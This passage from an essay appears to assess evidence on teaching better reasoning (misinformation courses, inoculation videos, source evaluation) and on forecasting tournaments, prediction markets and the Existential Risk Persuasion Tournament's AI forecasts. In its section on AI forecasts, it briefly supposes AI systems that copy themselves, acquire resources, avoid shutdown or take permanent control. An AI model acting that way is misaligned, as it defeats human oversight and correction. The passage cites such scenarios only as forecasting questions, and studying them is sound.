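The Bihar trial gives better evidence that such skills carry over to a new subject. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which was run with a state government agency in 583 villages. Families with a child aged 13 to 18 signed up for a free course before anyone knew what it would teach. Half of the villages got a course on misinformation, and the rest got one on conversational English. The misinformation course had four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks, held in local libraries after school. It covered confirmation bias, ways to check a source, and how to talk to a relative who passes on a false story, using only examples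 from health.

Soon after the course, the misinformation students were better than the English students at telling true health stories from false ones, by 0.32 standard deviations. This average includes everyone who signed up, although only about half attended all four sessions. Four months later, the researchers telephoned a random subset of 2,059 students. The gain was 0.26 on health stories and 0.31 on political stories from the 2024 election. The teachers had deliberately kept politics out of the classroom, so the students must have applied something general. They did not have to apply it to a very different task, however, since they were still rating short stories as accurate or not, and were told to do so in the survey.

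Nearly all of the gain came from rejecting false stories. The students were no better at recognising true ones, which almost everybody in Bihar already believed. On average, the course also did not change what students did when a choice required them to give something up. The researchers offered a lottery for either a newspaper or an entertainment magazine, and invited students to volunteer as local "truth ambassadors". Boys who had taken the course were more willing to act, but girls were not, perhaps because custom discourages them from contradicting people in public.

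In *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, Badrinathan tested hour-long, in-person lessons during India's 2019 elections, in a trial with 1,224 people, and found no effect. The longer teaching in Bihar did better, just as long practice did better than a short session in university classes.

### Short videos and fading memories

A campaign on social media can reach far more people than a school course, but it gets only a minute or two of each person's time. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five 90-second videos. Each warns viewers about one manipulation technique, such as presenting two options as if there were no others, and shows a harmless example. Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with vaccines.

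In randomised experiments online, the videos improved people's ability to recognise the technique (d between 0.28 and 0.68). They had less effect on people's ability to tell trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones (d between 0.10 and 0.44). The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one of them. Within a day, some of these viewers saw a quiz question about which technique a headline contained, as did a group of similar users who had not seen the videos. The 22,632 answers showed an effect of 0.09 on h, a measure of the difference between two percentages, which here means at most four or five more correct answers per 100 people. The users were matched rather than randomly assigned, so even this small difference may partly reflect who watches advertisements to the end.

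The quiz also told people to look for a technique, but nobody tells them to do that when they scroll through their messages. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) studied that more realistic situation in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* and found much less encouraging results.

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast resistance to misinformation fades, in five experiments with 11,759 people. The effect of reading a warning about a misleading petition that denies the scientific consensus on climate change was 0.74 on the first day, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. The effect of an online game about six manipulation techniques began at 0.78 and was no longer statistically detectable after nine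 days. The effect of the videos could last for a month.

How much people remembered of the message best predicted how long its effect lasted. Reading the climate warning a second time, after eight days, left an effect of 0.48 at 29 days, although the improvement over a single reading could have been due to chance. If memory is the limit, a government would have to repeat such messages indefinitely, as advertisers do. It would also have to choose its subjects in advance, because the text with the longest-lasting effect addressed one claim about one subject.

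### Judging the source instead of the claim

Most voters cannot check technical claims about AI themselves. They might do better to learn whom to believe, which seems to be teachable. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 experiments on teaching people to assess sources, with 17,120 participants. The average effect was g = 0.42, or 0.36 after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. The most effective method, at 0.55, was lateral reading, which researchers developed by watching professional fact-checkers. The reader looks up what other sites say about a web page's publisher instead of studying the page closely.

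The average effect of 0.42 is not a reliable guide to what a national programme would achieve. Results varied so much that a new study could find anything from −0.33, a moderate harm, to 1.17. Fendt and colleagues thought it unlikely that unpublished failures had distorted the average, but one of their own checks suggests otherwise. They estimated that about 16 per cent of all the tests researchers ran would have given a statistically significant result, whereas 51 per cent of the results they collected were significant.

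The comparison of class sizes matters for cost. The effect was 0.94 with fewer than five learners per teacher, 0.45 with five to 40, and 0.35 with more than 40. The first figure rests on only three results, though, and courses with no teacher had an effect of 0.46. Removing teachers might therefore reduce the effect less than one would expect, but the studies differed in too many other ways to be sure. A bigger gap in the evidence is that 59 of the 64 studies took place in schools or universities, and most adults are in neither.

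### The arithmetic of dilution

A programme that teaches part of a population moves the average by the size of its effect multiplied by the share of people it reaches. Take the average debiasing course, with an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, and suppose it reaches 5 per cent of adults while everyone else stays the same:

0.26 × 0.05 = 0.013

The average person would then reason about as well as someone at the 50.5th percentile did before. If 60 per cent of the gain fades, the shift is 0.005 standard deviations.

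Reaching 5 per cent of adults would be a considerable achievement. In a country with 250 million adults, it would mean teaching 12.5 million people. Amar and colleagues estimate the full cost of their course at $4.84 per student, so the total would be about $60 million, and much more at the wages of a rich country. A course with an effect of 0.26 would have to reach 38 per cent of adults to move the average by 0.1.

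Videos do better by this measure. If a video with the 0.09 effect found on YouTube reached half of all adults, it would move the average by 0.045, more than three times as far. But it would improve a much less useful skill, naming a trick when asked about it within a day of watching.

Supporters of public programmes can fairly object that averages mislead. Trained people may teach others, who would then change too. Or a small group of very good reasoners may matter more than a tiny improvement in everybody.

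### Do the skills spread?

The best evidence that the benefits of training spread beyond the students comes from Bihar. When the researchers telephoned the students after four months, they also questioned one parent or guardian in each household. Parents of trained students were 0.27 standard deviations better at telling true health stories from false ones, a gain as large as the students' own.

This result is striking because the parents attended none of the lessons. But the students brought home lesson summaries and had homework that involved talking to their families. Amar and colleagues reliably detected improvement in the parents only on health stories, while the students also improved on political ones. The parents most likely learned facts about health rather than a better way of judging stories.

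In Uganda, researchers also tested whether ideas spread from parents to children. They randomly chose some parents of the primary school pupils to hear a podcast that taught much the same ideas as the lessons. Among children in schools without the lessons, those whose parents were given the podcast later averaged 53.6 per cent on the test, compared with 55.1 per cent for the other children. There was no sign of a benefit, though a comparison of only 133 children could have missed a modest one.

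There is even less evidence about friends and classmates. In the East African secondary schools, 82 per cent of trained students said they had used the lessons to challenge adults at home, and 85 per cent said they had challenged other students or friends, but nobody tested the people they challenged. In Bihar, some villages in the trial were close enough to share schools, so trained students could have passed on what they learned to untrained classmates. That would narrow the gap between the two groups in those villages. Amar and colleagues saw this pattern in three of their seven outcomes, but not in the ability to tell true stories from false ones.

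The shift would remain small even under generous assumptions about families. If both parents of every trained student gained as much as the student but taught no one else, a programme would reach three times as many people, and the shift of 0.013 would become 0.039. To reach more people, the parents would have to teach others, who would have to teach others in turn. Suppose each person who learns the skill passes it on undiminished to r others on average. If r is less than 1, the total number reached is the number originally trained divided by (1 − r). The programme's reach doubles at r = 0.5 and grows fivefold at r = 0.8. For the skill to keep spreading until no one is left to teach, r must be at least 1. No trial has measured how much parents pass on to other people, or any later step.

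### When a few very good reasoners are enough

The objection about thresholds is stronger. Suppose a country needs people who reason better than about 98 per cent of its population does now, which puts them two standard deviations above the average. If scores follow a bell curve, 2.3 per cent of untrained people meet that threshold. A course that raises every student's score by 0.26 standard deviations would increase the share among its students to 4.1 per cent. Teaching 12.5 million people would then produce about 230,000 extra people above the threshold, although the share in the whole country would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

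Real courses may add more people to the top of the range than this calculation allows. Both versions of Informed Health Choices had a second, higher mark that indicated mastery. A year after the primary school course, 28.9 per cent of trained children reached it, compared with 4.9 per cent of the others. In the secondary schools, the figures were 15.5 and 2.4 per cent. In each case, training went with about six times as many high scorers, and most of this difference would not have been visible from an average alone. The high scorers had mastered a short list of ideas about medical claims, which is far from being outstanding judges of evidence in general.

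The extra high scorers would help only if they ended up in positions where their judgement mattered, and a programme for the whole public cannot arrange that. There may also be thresholds for a whole society. A close referendum can be decided by half a per cent of the votes, and 5 per cent of adults could supply that if one in ten of them switched to the same side. If the vote was not close, the same programme would not change the result. A small shift therefore helps a country more if it is already near a threshold, and not at all if it is far from one.

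### A calendar for a school course

Schools are the only institution that could, in time, teach nearly everybody, and some governments are open to the idea. Amar and colleagues mention that New Jersey requires media literacy teaching from kindergarten onwards and that Finland has long included it in its curriculum, although neither waited for trials to show that it worked.

Adoption can still be slow. Teachers and officials in East Africa said a major barrier to spreading the health lessons was their absence from the curriculum and the national examinations. Lessons planned for 40 minutes sometimes took 120, leaving less time for other subjects. Incomplete records suggest that the course made little difference to national examination marks in the Ugandan primary schools, so concern for those marks gives head teachers no reason to adopt or avoid it. According to a Stanford Social Innovation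 Review article on the Bihar trial, some of the politicians who would have to approve such lessons benefit from misinformation.

No trial shows how long this takes, so the dates below rest on assumptions. At the ordinary pace, a government decides in 2027, spends two years changing the curriculum and examinations, then two more training teachers, and starts with 15-year-olds. At the fast pace, the government uses existing materials, spends one year approving them and another training teachers, and starts with 17-year-olds. Both paces are based on national elections every four years and people holding senior posts between the ages of 50 and 60.

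| Step | Ordinary pace | Fast pace |
|---|---|---|
| Government decides | 2027 | 2027 |
| First lessons | 2031 | 2029 |
| First pupils turn 18 | 2034 | 2030 |
| First pupils vote in a national election | 2034–2038 | 2030–2034 |
| First pupils hold senior posts | 2066–2076 | 2062–2072 |

Moving faster brings the first votes forward by four years, but the first senior officials still take office in the 2060s. A country whose leaders take office at 40 would have them a decade earlier.

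The first voters to have taken the course would also be few. If adults' ages are spread evenly across about 60 years, each school year adds about 1.7 per cent of the adult population. At the ordinary pace, a compulsory course would reach 5 per cent of adults in 2036 and about 17 per cent in 2043. With an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, the average adult would have improved by 0.043 standard deviations by 2043 if nobody had forgotten anything. The school trials followed their pupils for a year at most, so they provide little evidence of how much a 50-year-old will remember of a course taken at 15.

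The adults around the pupils could benefit sooner. If parents elsewhere learn from their children as they did in Bihar, the first would do so in 2031, three years before their children can vote. Teachers would learn even earlier. A year after the secondary school course, 73 per cent of the teachers who had taught it reached the mark for mastery, compared with 12.5 per cent of teachers in the other schools. The share among their own students was far lower than 73 per cent.

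## What forecasting platforms have achieved

A school course that starts in the next few years would produce its first ministers in the 2060s. Forecasting offers a way round this delay, because a few skilled people can work out good probabilities for ministers and everyone else to use. Researchers have shown fairly convincingly that some people can forecast world politics over the next few months, but it is much less clear whether anyone makes better decisions because of their forecasts.

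### How many judgements become one probability

In a forecasting tournament, competitors estimate the probability of events whose outcomes will later be known, and they can revise their estimates as often as they like. One question in 2011 was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes these contests as a way to find out which people, teams or algorithms make the most accurate estimates, and on which subjects.

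The organisers then combine the forecasts, most simply by averaging them. The winners of the best-known tournament gave some forecasters more weight than others, favoured recent forecasts over old ones, and then moved the result further from 50 per cent. The last step makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. If ten people each say 70 per cent for different reasons, someone who knew all ten reasons would be more confident than any of them. One way to make this adjustment is to square the odds, which turns 70 per cent (odds of 7 to 3) into 84 per cent (49 to 9).

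Metaculus is a public website that works like a permanent tournament. Anyone can join without staking money, and the site publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. If five people answer 10, 20, 25, 40 and 90 per cent on the same day, the median is 25 per cent. The average would be 37 per cent, because the 90 per cent forecast pulls it up.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When the price is 58 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 70 per cent chance will want to buy, expecting to make 12 cents on each contract. Such purchases push the price up until buyers and sellers balance, so people read the price as a probability. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, and Manifold uses play money. Traders with good information have a reason to bet heavily, which moves the price towards the truth, although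 rich traders without it can move the price too.

Prediction markets price distant events poorly. If money can earn 4 per cent a year elsewhere, even a trader who is certain that something will happen in ten years should pay only about 68 cents for a contract that pays $1 when it does. The price of a contract on human extinction would stay near zero however dangerous AI became, because no winner would be alive to collect.

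### Scoring a forecast

Tournaments usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors on every possible answer. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of someone who puts the chance of an event at 90 per cent, and so the chance that it won't happen at 10 per cent:

If it happens: (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

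If it doesn't: (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62

Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, which is the worst possible. A person who answers 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question always gets 0.5. The confident forecaster scores 0.48 better than that when right and 1.12 worse when wrong, and so needs more than two correct forecasts to make up for one wrong one.

The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q, the expected score is

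2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p)

The first part is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. The second part comes from the uncertainty of the event. A forecaster who believes 70 per cent and says so expects a score of 0.42. Claiming to be certain would raise the expected score to 0.6, which is worse.

Organisers average the score over all the days a question is open, so a forecaster who gets the right answer early does better than one who switches to it on the last day.

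### Training, teamwork and selection

Besides the detective game, the US intelligence agencies funded a forecasting tournament between five university groups, which their research arm, IARPA, ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. Its entry included a randomised experiment, which makes the project unusually good evidence on whether training helps people judge real events.

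The first year began with 2,246 participants. They were randomly assigned to receive no training, a module of about 45 minutes on probability, or a similar module on imagining different futures. They were also randomly assigned to work alone, work alone but see other people's forecasts, join a team, or trade in a market.

The probability module taught people to begin with a reference class, a set of similar past cases that shows how often such things happen. It also taught them to average the estimates of polls, models and experts, and to watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. One question asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea within four months. The best forecasters started at roughly 20 per cent, the usual rate for a period of that length, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. Then a Chinese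 fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

Over many questions, however, the training improved accuracy. Trained forecasters' Brier scores were about 10 per cent better than untrained forecasters' in the first year, 12 per cent better in the second, 6 per cent in the third and 7 per cent in the fourth. In standard deviations of forecasters' scores, the gap (d) was about 0.5 in the first year and 0.3 in the third. Even the lower figure is slightly above the average of 0.26 for debiasing courses, and it comes from predicting real events such as wars and elections rather than answering a psychologist's test questions.

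The gain lasted through each season of eight to ten months. But people took the module at the start of every season and could return to it at any time, so the experiment can't show how much they would have remembered without repeating or reviewing it. They also knew they were in a contest and would be scored on every answer. A voter reading the news doesn't have the module to consult and isn't scored.

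In the second year, Mellers and colleagues reduced the training to the probability module and put the 60 best forecasters of the first year, the top 2 per cent, into five teams of their own. They called these people superforecasters. The average Brier scores for questions that stayed open at least a month make it possible to compare training, teamwork and selection:

| Forecasters in the second year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
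|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training improved the score of people working alone by 0.03, and putting untrained people into teams improved their score by 0.07. The superforecasters were 0.09 ahead of the trained teams. Someone who gave the correct answer the same probability on every yes-or-no question would score 0.39 if that probability were about 56 per cent, 0.36 if it were about 58 per cent, 0.28 if it were about 63 per cent and 0.19 if it were about 69 per cent.

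Teamwork improved accuracy because members shared news and debated their reasons. Members who commented more were also more accurate, though this may be because they were more motivated.

The superforecasters' lead is harder to explain, because the researchers picked them for their results instead of assigning them at random. They worked with other strong forecasters, and they worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Frequent revision improves a score as news comes in. But the superforecasters were already far ahead in the first week, when there was less news to react to, so something else must have contributed.

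Luck was not the main reason either. If it had been, the superforecasters would have fallen back towards the average in the following season. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers 2015) reports that they did not in either of two years. According to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock 2015), people's accuracy was surprisingly consistent over time, and those with higher intelligence, more political knowledge and more open minds tended to do better. The superforecasters probably had much of their ability before the project identified them.

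Finding people who are already good at forecasting and grouping them together seems to improve forecasts much more than a short course does. This is encouraging for a government that wants better forecasts, but it doesn't improve everybody else's reasoning. Even the untrained forecasters were far from typical, since they all had a degree, nearly two thirds had some postgraduate education, and they had completed about two hours of tests to get in.

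### The dispute over funding

In 2026, people in the field argued publicly about whether this work had been worth the money. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Abramovitch (2026) estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Abramovitch had once ranked first on Manifold, and so had reason to want forecasting skill taken seriously.

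Abramovitch argued that the field had started with a tool and then gone looking for problems. After years of grants to forecasting, Abramovitch could not find a case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision about something donors care about. Donors to other causes can point to hens that no longer live in cages or to people who didn't die of malaria. The money had mostly gone to platforms and software. Abramovitch reasoned that if the forecasts themselves were so valuable, somebody would be paying good forecasters to answer important questions. Abramovitch blamed the continued funding on culture, saying that forecasting is fun and that moving a market from 57 to 53 per cent feels like improving the world.

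Abramovitch got the rough total of $100 million by adding up grants in a funder's spreadsheets. The Swift Centre, a British forecasting organisation that the post listed as having received millions, replied that it had earned most of its income from clients. Another participant in the discussion thought that perhaps $10 million a year of the money for AI and the long-term future went to forecasting, and only if one counted projects such as *AI 2027*, which is a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, not a platform.

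If forecasting platforms cost $100 million, they would break even by making $10 billion of other spending 1 per cent more effective. Governments and donors spend far more than $10 billion on questions that forecasts could inform, so that bar is low if they use the forecasts, but even accurate forecasts are worth nothing to them if they don't.

Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute and founded it with Tetlock and others, wrote the most detailed reply. The institute pays experts and superforecasters to answer questions about subjects such as AI and biological weapons. Rosenberg agreed with many of the criticisms but thought the work had already influenced some important decisions.

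The best public example is a grant programme for better AI benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems' abilities. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, invited the proposals after the institute held a tournament in 2022 on threats to human survival. Forecasters in the tournament expected AI systems to master most existing benchmarks within a few years. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's effects. Coefficient Giving's staff told the institute that the tournament had influenced the programme, and the public announcement cites the tournament.

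The forecasts did affect this decision, though they were only part of the inspiration for it. The reasoning makes sense, because a test that every AI system will soon pass is no use as a warning. The funder also supports forecasting and makes forecasts about its own grants, so it was far more receptive than most governments would be. Counting the programme as a benefit to the world would also require knowing whether the new benchmarks improved any decision about AI.

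Rosenberg's other public examples are citations of the institute's work in the International AI Safety Report, the AI Index, reports by the American research institute RAND, and several newspapers. A citation shows that somebody found a forecast relevant, but not that a minister or chief executive chose differently because of it.

The most important examples are private. Rosenberg wrote that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on what safeguards more capable systems need, and had advised senior US national security officials. The institute has described such cases to its funders in confidence. Outsiders can't check how much difference the advice made, or whether it was for the better. A forecast that led people to underestimate a danger would also count as influence.

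That possibility is serious because, as Rosenberg conceded, superforecasters and typical experts had often underestimated progress in AI. The institute was still trying to identify people whose AI forecasts deserve trust. Rosenberg called the impact so far "far from the dream" and admitted that forecasts of a policy's effects often didn't meet decision-makers' needs, and that numbers worked best alongside detailed research, which often didn't exist.

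Abramovitch is right that the public record contains very little proof that forecasting has led to better decisions. That is a good reason to stop funding more general platforms, and in the discussion, people who make their living from forecasting said much the same about platforms. It is a weaker argument against funding forecasts requested by a named official, because funders have rarely tried that. A grant investigator at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, thought it was too early to know whether such work succeeds.

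In February 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, which had granted $15.9 million in 2025, according to one participant in the debate. It still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI. EA Funds, which gives out smaller donors' money, lists forecasting as a supporting field in its new fund for transformative AI. Donors therefore still fund some forecasting, but it now has to compete with other ways of making AI safer.

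### Bringing forecasts into government

People who have tried to sell forecasts to large institutions tend to blame the institutions more than the forecasts. The founder of a business that has run forecasting systems for more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks wrote during the dispute that clients had cancelled because too few employees took part or because senior managers ignored the results, never because the predictions were inaccurate. Acting on an unwelcome forecast would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control. The founder had an interest in defending the forecasts' accuracy, but was also admitting that customers had little use for them.

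James Newport saw the problem as an official at the British Treasury before becoming executive director of the Swift Centre, which has since worked with the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and the science ministry. In *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, Newport (2026) complains that forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of a question and too little time on whether it is the right one. Precise wording matters because nobody can score forecasts on a vague question, but a question precise enough to score may no longer be the one the minister had in mind.

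An accurate forecast can be useless if it doesn't change a decision. Suppose a precaution costs £10 million and would prevent a loss of £100 million. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is more than 10 per cent. If better forecasting raises the estimated chance from 40 to 60 per cent, a minister should buy the precaution just as before. A smaller rise, from 8 to 12 per cent, would reverse the decision.

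Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which invited work on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, makes a similar point about elections. Most people wouldn't know what to do differently if a candidate's chance of winning rose from 45 to 60 per cent. Knowing what would follow from a choice, such as how far emissions would fall under a particular carbon tax, is often more helpful. Rosenberg's institute has found the same with safeguards against AI-assisted cyberattacks. Forecasts of this kind are difficult to check, because if the government rejects the tax, nobody will find out how good the forecast of its effects was.

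Metaculus has experimented with such questions, with disappointing results. In Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026), a former chief technology officer of the site writes that it has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years "with minimal institutional impact". This is damaging evidence because the writer helped to build the platform and still believes in forecasting. Nuño Sempere, who writes a forecasting newsletter, calls this lack of impact the "Cassandra problem" in *Feedback loops for forecasting funding, builders' programs, corporate forecasting* (2025), after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. To do any good, correct predictions must also reach people in a setting where they will use them.

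Even intelligence agencies, which paid for the research, stopped using some of its results. American intelligence officers could once use their classified knowledge to place bets, without money, on national security questions in an internal programme. According to the journalist Sasha Ingber, the programme has closed.

According to Newport, in 2026 the Swift Centre was advising a British minister's team on a central part of its policy, and Newport was about to join an influential government committee to help with its forecasts. Both are promising because the forecasters work directly with decision-makers, though it is too soon to know the results.

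Forecasting might also help institutions in ways that have little to do with accuracy. An investigator at Founders Pledge, looking into a grant to start a forecasting group at an international security think tank, interviewed people who knew the field. Almost all of them saw good forecasts as a by-product of the work they valued, such as finding useful questions and making colleagues say exactly where they disagreed. The investigator knew of no important institution that would act differently on a forecast of 63 per cent than on one of 65 per cent. If these people are right, donors should spend less on making forecasts slightly more accurate and more on getting officials to take part.

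A randomised trial could settle some of this by giving forecasts to some decision-makers and not others. An economist who works on a forecasting platform for social scientists said in the debate that one was being prepared. Until its results are available, the only evidence that forecasts improve official decisions is testimony from people who produce the forecasts.

### What users and the public learn

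Platforms might still be worthwhile if they made their users better thinkers. In the Good Judgment Project's fourth year, however, people who had competed before were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, even though regular scoring should help by exposing overconfidence that can go unnoticed in ordinary life. Forecasters who made more predictions per question generally did better, but this may be because able and motivated people revise more often. Only the short course, which was randomly assigned, clearly taught individuals something.

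The training may have taught fairly general skills. In the same year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of ten lessons they had used. Forecasts based on comparisons with similar past cases were more accurate, while those that used the lessons about political actors and institutions were not. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the idea that a method can help across many subjects. The experiment did not test whether the same people then chose better mortgages or judged news stories more carefully.

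Platforms may have changed the habits of some small communities. One participant in the funding debate had worked in two offices where Manifold made people more inclined to state their beliefs as probabilities, and had seen this affect which projects their colleagues chose. The people in those offices already liked that way of thinking. Several skilled forecasters, however, lost time to the sites, which they described as addictive.

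Most people never make a forecast and see the platforms only in the news. Journalists increasingly quote Polymarket's odds on wars and court cases, and these are sometimes more accurate than what experts say. In June 2025, when many specialists on the Middle East doubted that the United States would attack Iran's nuclear sites, prediction markets put the chance of strikes that week at 58 per cent, and the United States attacked soon after. Some supporters also credit markets with improving election coverage since 2016, when prominent outlets gave Hillary Clinton about a 99 per cent chance of victory. Readers who see better odds may well hold more accurate beliefs, but they are no better prepared for the next question because they don't learn how anyone arrived at the number.

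In *How Markets Price Reality*, Goodell and Ugalde fear that market odds could make public knowledge worse. They argue that markets turn disputed facts into things to trade, and that the prices then feed back into news stories and official decisions. A price set by a few wealthy gamblers looks as authoritative on television as one that reflects real knowledge.

Prediction markets have grown enormously, but little of that growth involves information that anybody needs. According to Asterisk, bettors now trade billions of dollars a month on Kalshi and Polymarket. About 90 per cent of the money on Kalshi goes on sport, and more than 80 per cent on Polymarket goes on sport, elections and cryptocurrency prices. From about 194,000 markets, the former Metaculus officer picked out 6,797 that might help somebody make a decision. Monthly trading on these peaked at $534 million around the 2024 US election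 and has since fallen to about $466 million. Their accuracy stopped improving in early 2025.

People who came to bet on football have not so far stayed to bet on epidemics, as supporters had hoped they would. Kalshi's weekly questions about Covid in 2021 attracted an average of about $8,000 each, too little to produce a credible price, and no hospital system or public health agency seems to have used them. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, one market gave a 3 per cent chance that German cases would reach a level they then exceeded.

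Betting also does harm, which has to be weighed against the benefits. Scott Alexander, a blogger who had promoted prediction markets for years, wrote in *Mantic Monday* that he regretted any part he had played in bringing sports gambling to Americans through them. British law also treats prediction markets as gambling. Murray (2026), a minister, confirmed in *Gambling*, a written answer to Parliament, that any prediction market would need a Gambling Commission licence to operate in Great Britain.

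Markets about AI are still tiny by comparison. Asterisk counted a few dozen, with $25 million bet in total. Many ask which company will have the best model on a certain date, and Kalshi's weekly version is settled by a public vote on which chatbot gives better answers. A government deciding whether an AI system is safe to release would learn almost nothing from the prices in these markets.

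## Whether better reasoners judge AI more accurately

Superforecasters offer a good test of the third premise. They have shown that they reason well about wars, elections and treaties, and most have no special knowledge of AI. If general reasoning is enough to judge AI well, their forecasts about it should be accurate.

### A tournament about human extinction

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It called the contest the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament because participants could win prizes for arguments that improved other people's forecasts, as well as for their own accuracy. Participants forecast alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.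 According to *The Extinction Tournament* (Alexander, 2023), the organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would lead everyone to the same good predictions.

That did not happen with AI. At the end of the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 and 2.1 per cent. Hadshar, who summarised the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, notes that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject.

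The teams also wrote down their reasons. Those who expected slow progress pointed to about 75 years of failed optimistic predictions about AI, and many thought current methods would need a fundamental breakthrough. Those who expected fast progress based their view on the language models of the previous year or two. One team wrote that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

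### Eight weeks on a single question

Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and that a few months of discussion, which also covered a dozen other subjects, was too little to absorb them. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The participants read, debated online and talked by video for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

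From start to finish, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the median worried participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of the language model GPT-4.

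Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the disagreement. Unfamiliarity is also a poor explanation, at least for people who had just spent 80 hours on the arguments. But the researchers had picked these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, and staff of the project's funder had suggested some of those who were worried about AI. More typical experts and forecasters might have been easier to persuade.

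Much of the eight weeks went into looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change somebody's mind, preferably by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a good one. A worried participant who starts at 25 per cent thinks a certain event has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, the participant's estimate of the risk will fall to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7:

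0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25

A person's possible future estimates of the risk, weighted by how likely each is, must average to their present estimate. Anyone who expects, on balance, to be less worried in 2030 should be less worried already. This limits how much a crux can be expected to bring two people together. If they agree on how likely the event is, each expects to end up on average where they began, so the expected gap between them stays the same. They can expect the gap to narrow only if they also disagree about the near future, and near-term questions explained little of this dispute.

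One of the most useful questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants' answers implied that settling this question would narrow a typical gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would shift their views.

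The two groups were much closer on some broader questions. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100 (90 per cent for the median sceptic and 88 for the median worried participant). 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out that the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

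The gap may also look wider than it is because the project defined catastrophe narrowly. It counted only extinction, or a collapse of the economy or population lasting at least a million years. The 0.12 per cent forecast therefore excludes a future in which AI systems take permanent control but leave people alive and prosperous. The sceptics also took the risk seriously. One called a 1 per cent risk high, and another thought that a 1 per cent chance of most people dying called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance.

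In making their forecasts, the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the fact that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. The worried participants also trusted arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, one reader argued that a long argument is probably weak if it fails to persuade people chosen for their record of accurate prediction. Another pointed out that the worried group instead saw humanity's survival as depending on many things going right. Knowing about the conjunction fallacy doesn't settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about whether catastrophe or survival requires the long list of conditions.

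### Who has been right about the speed of AI

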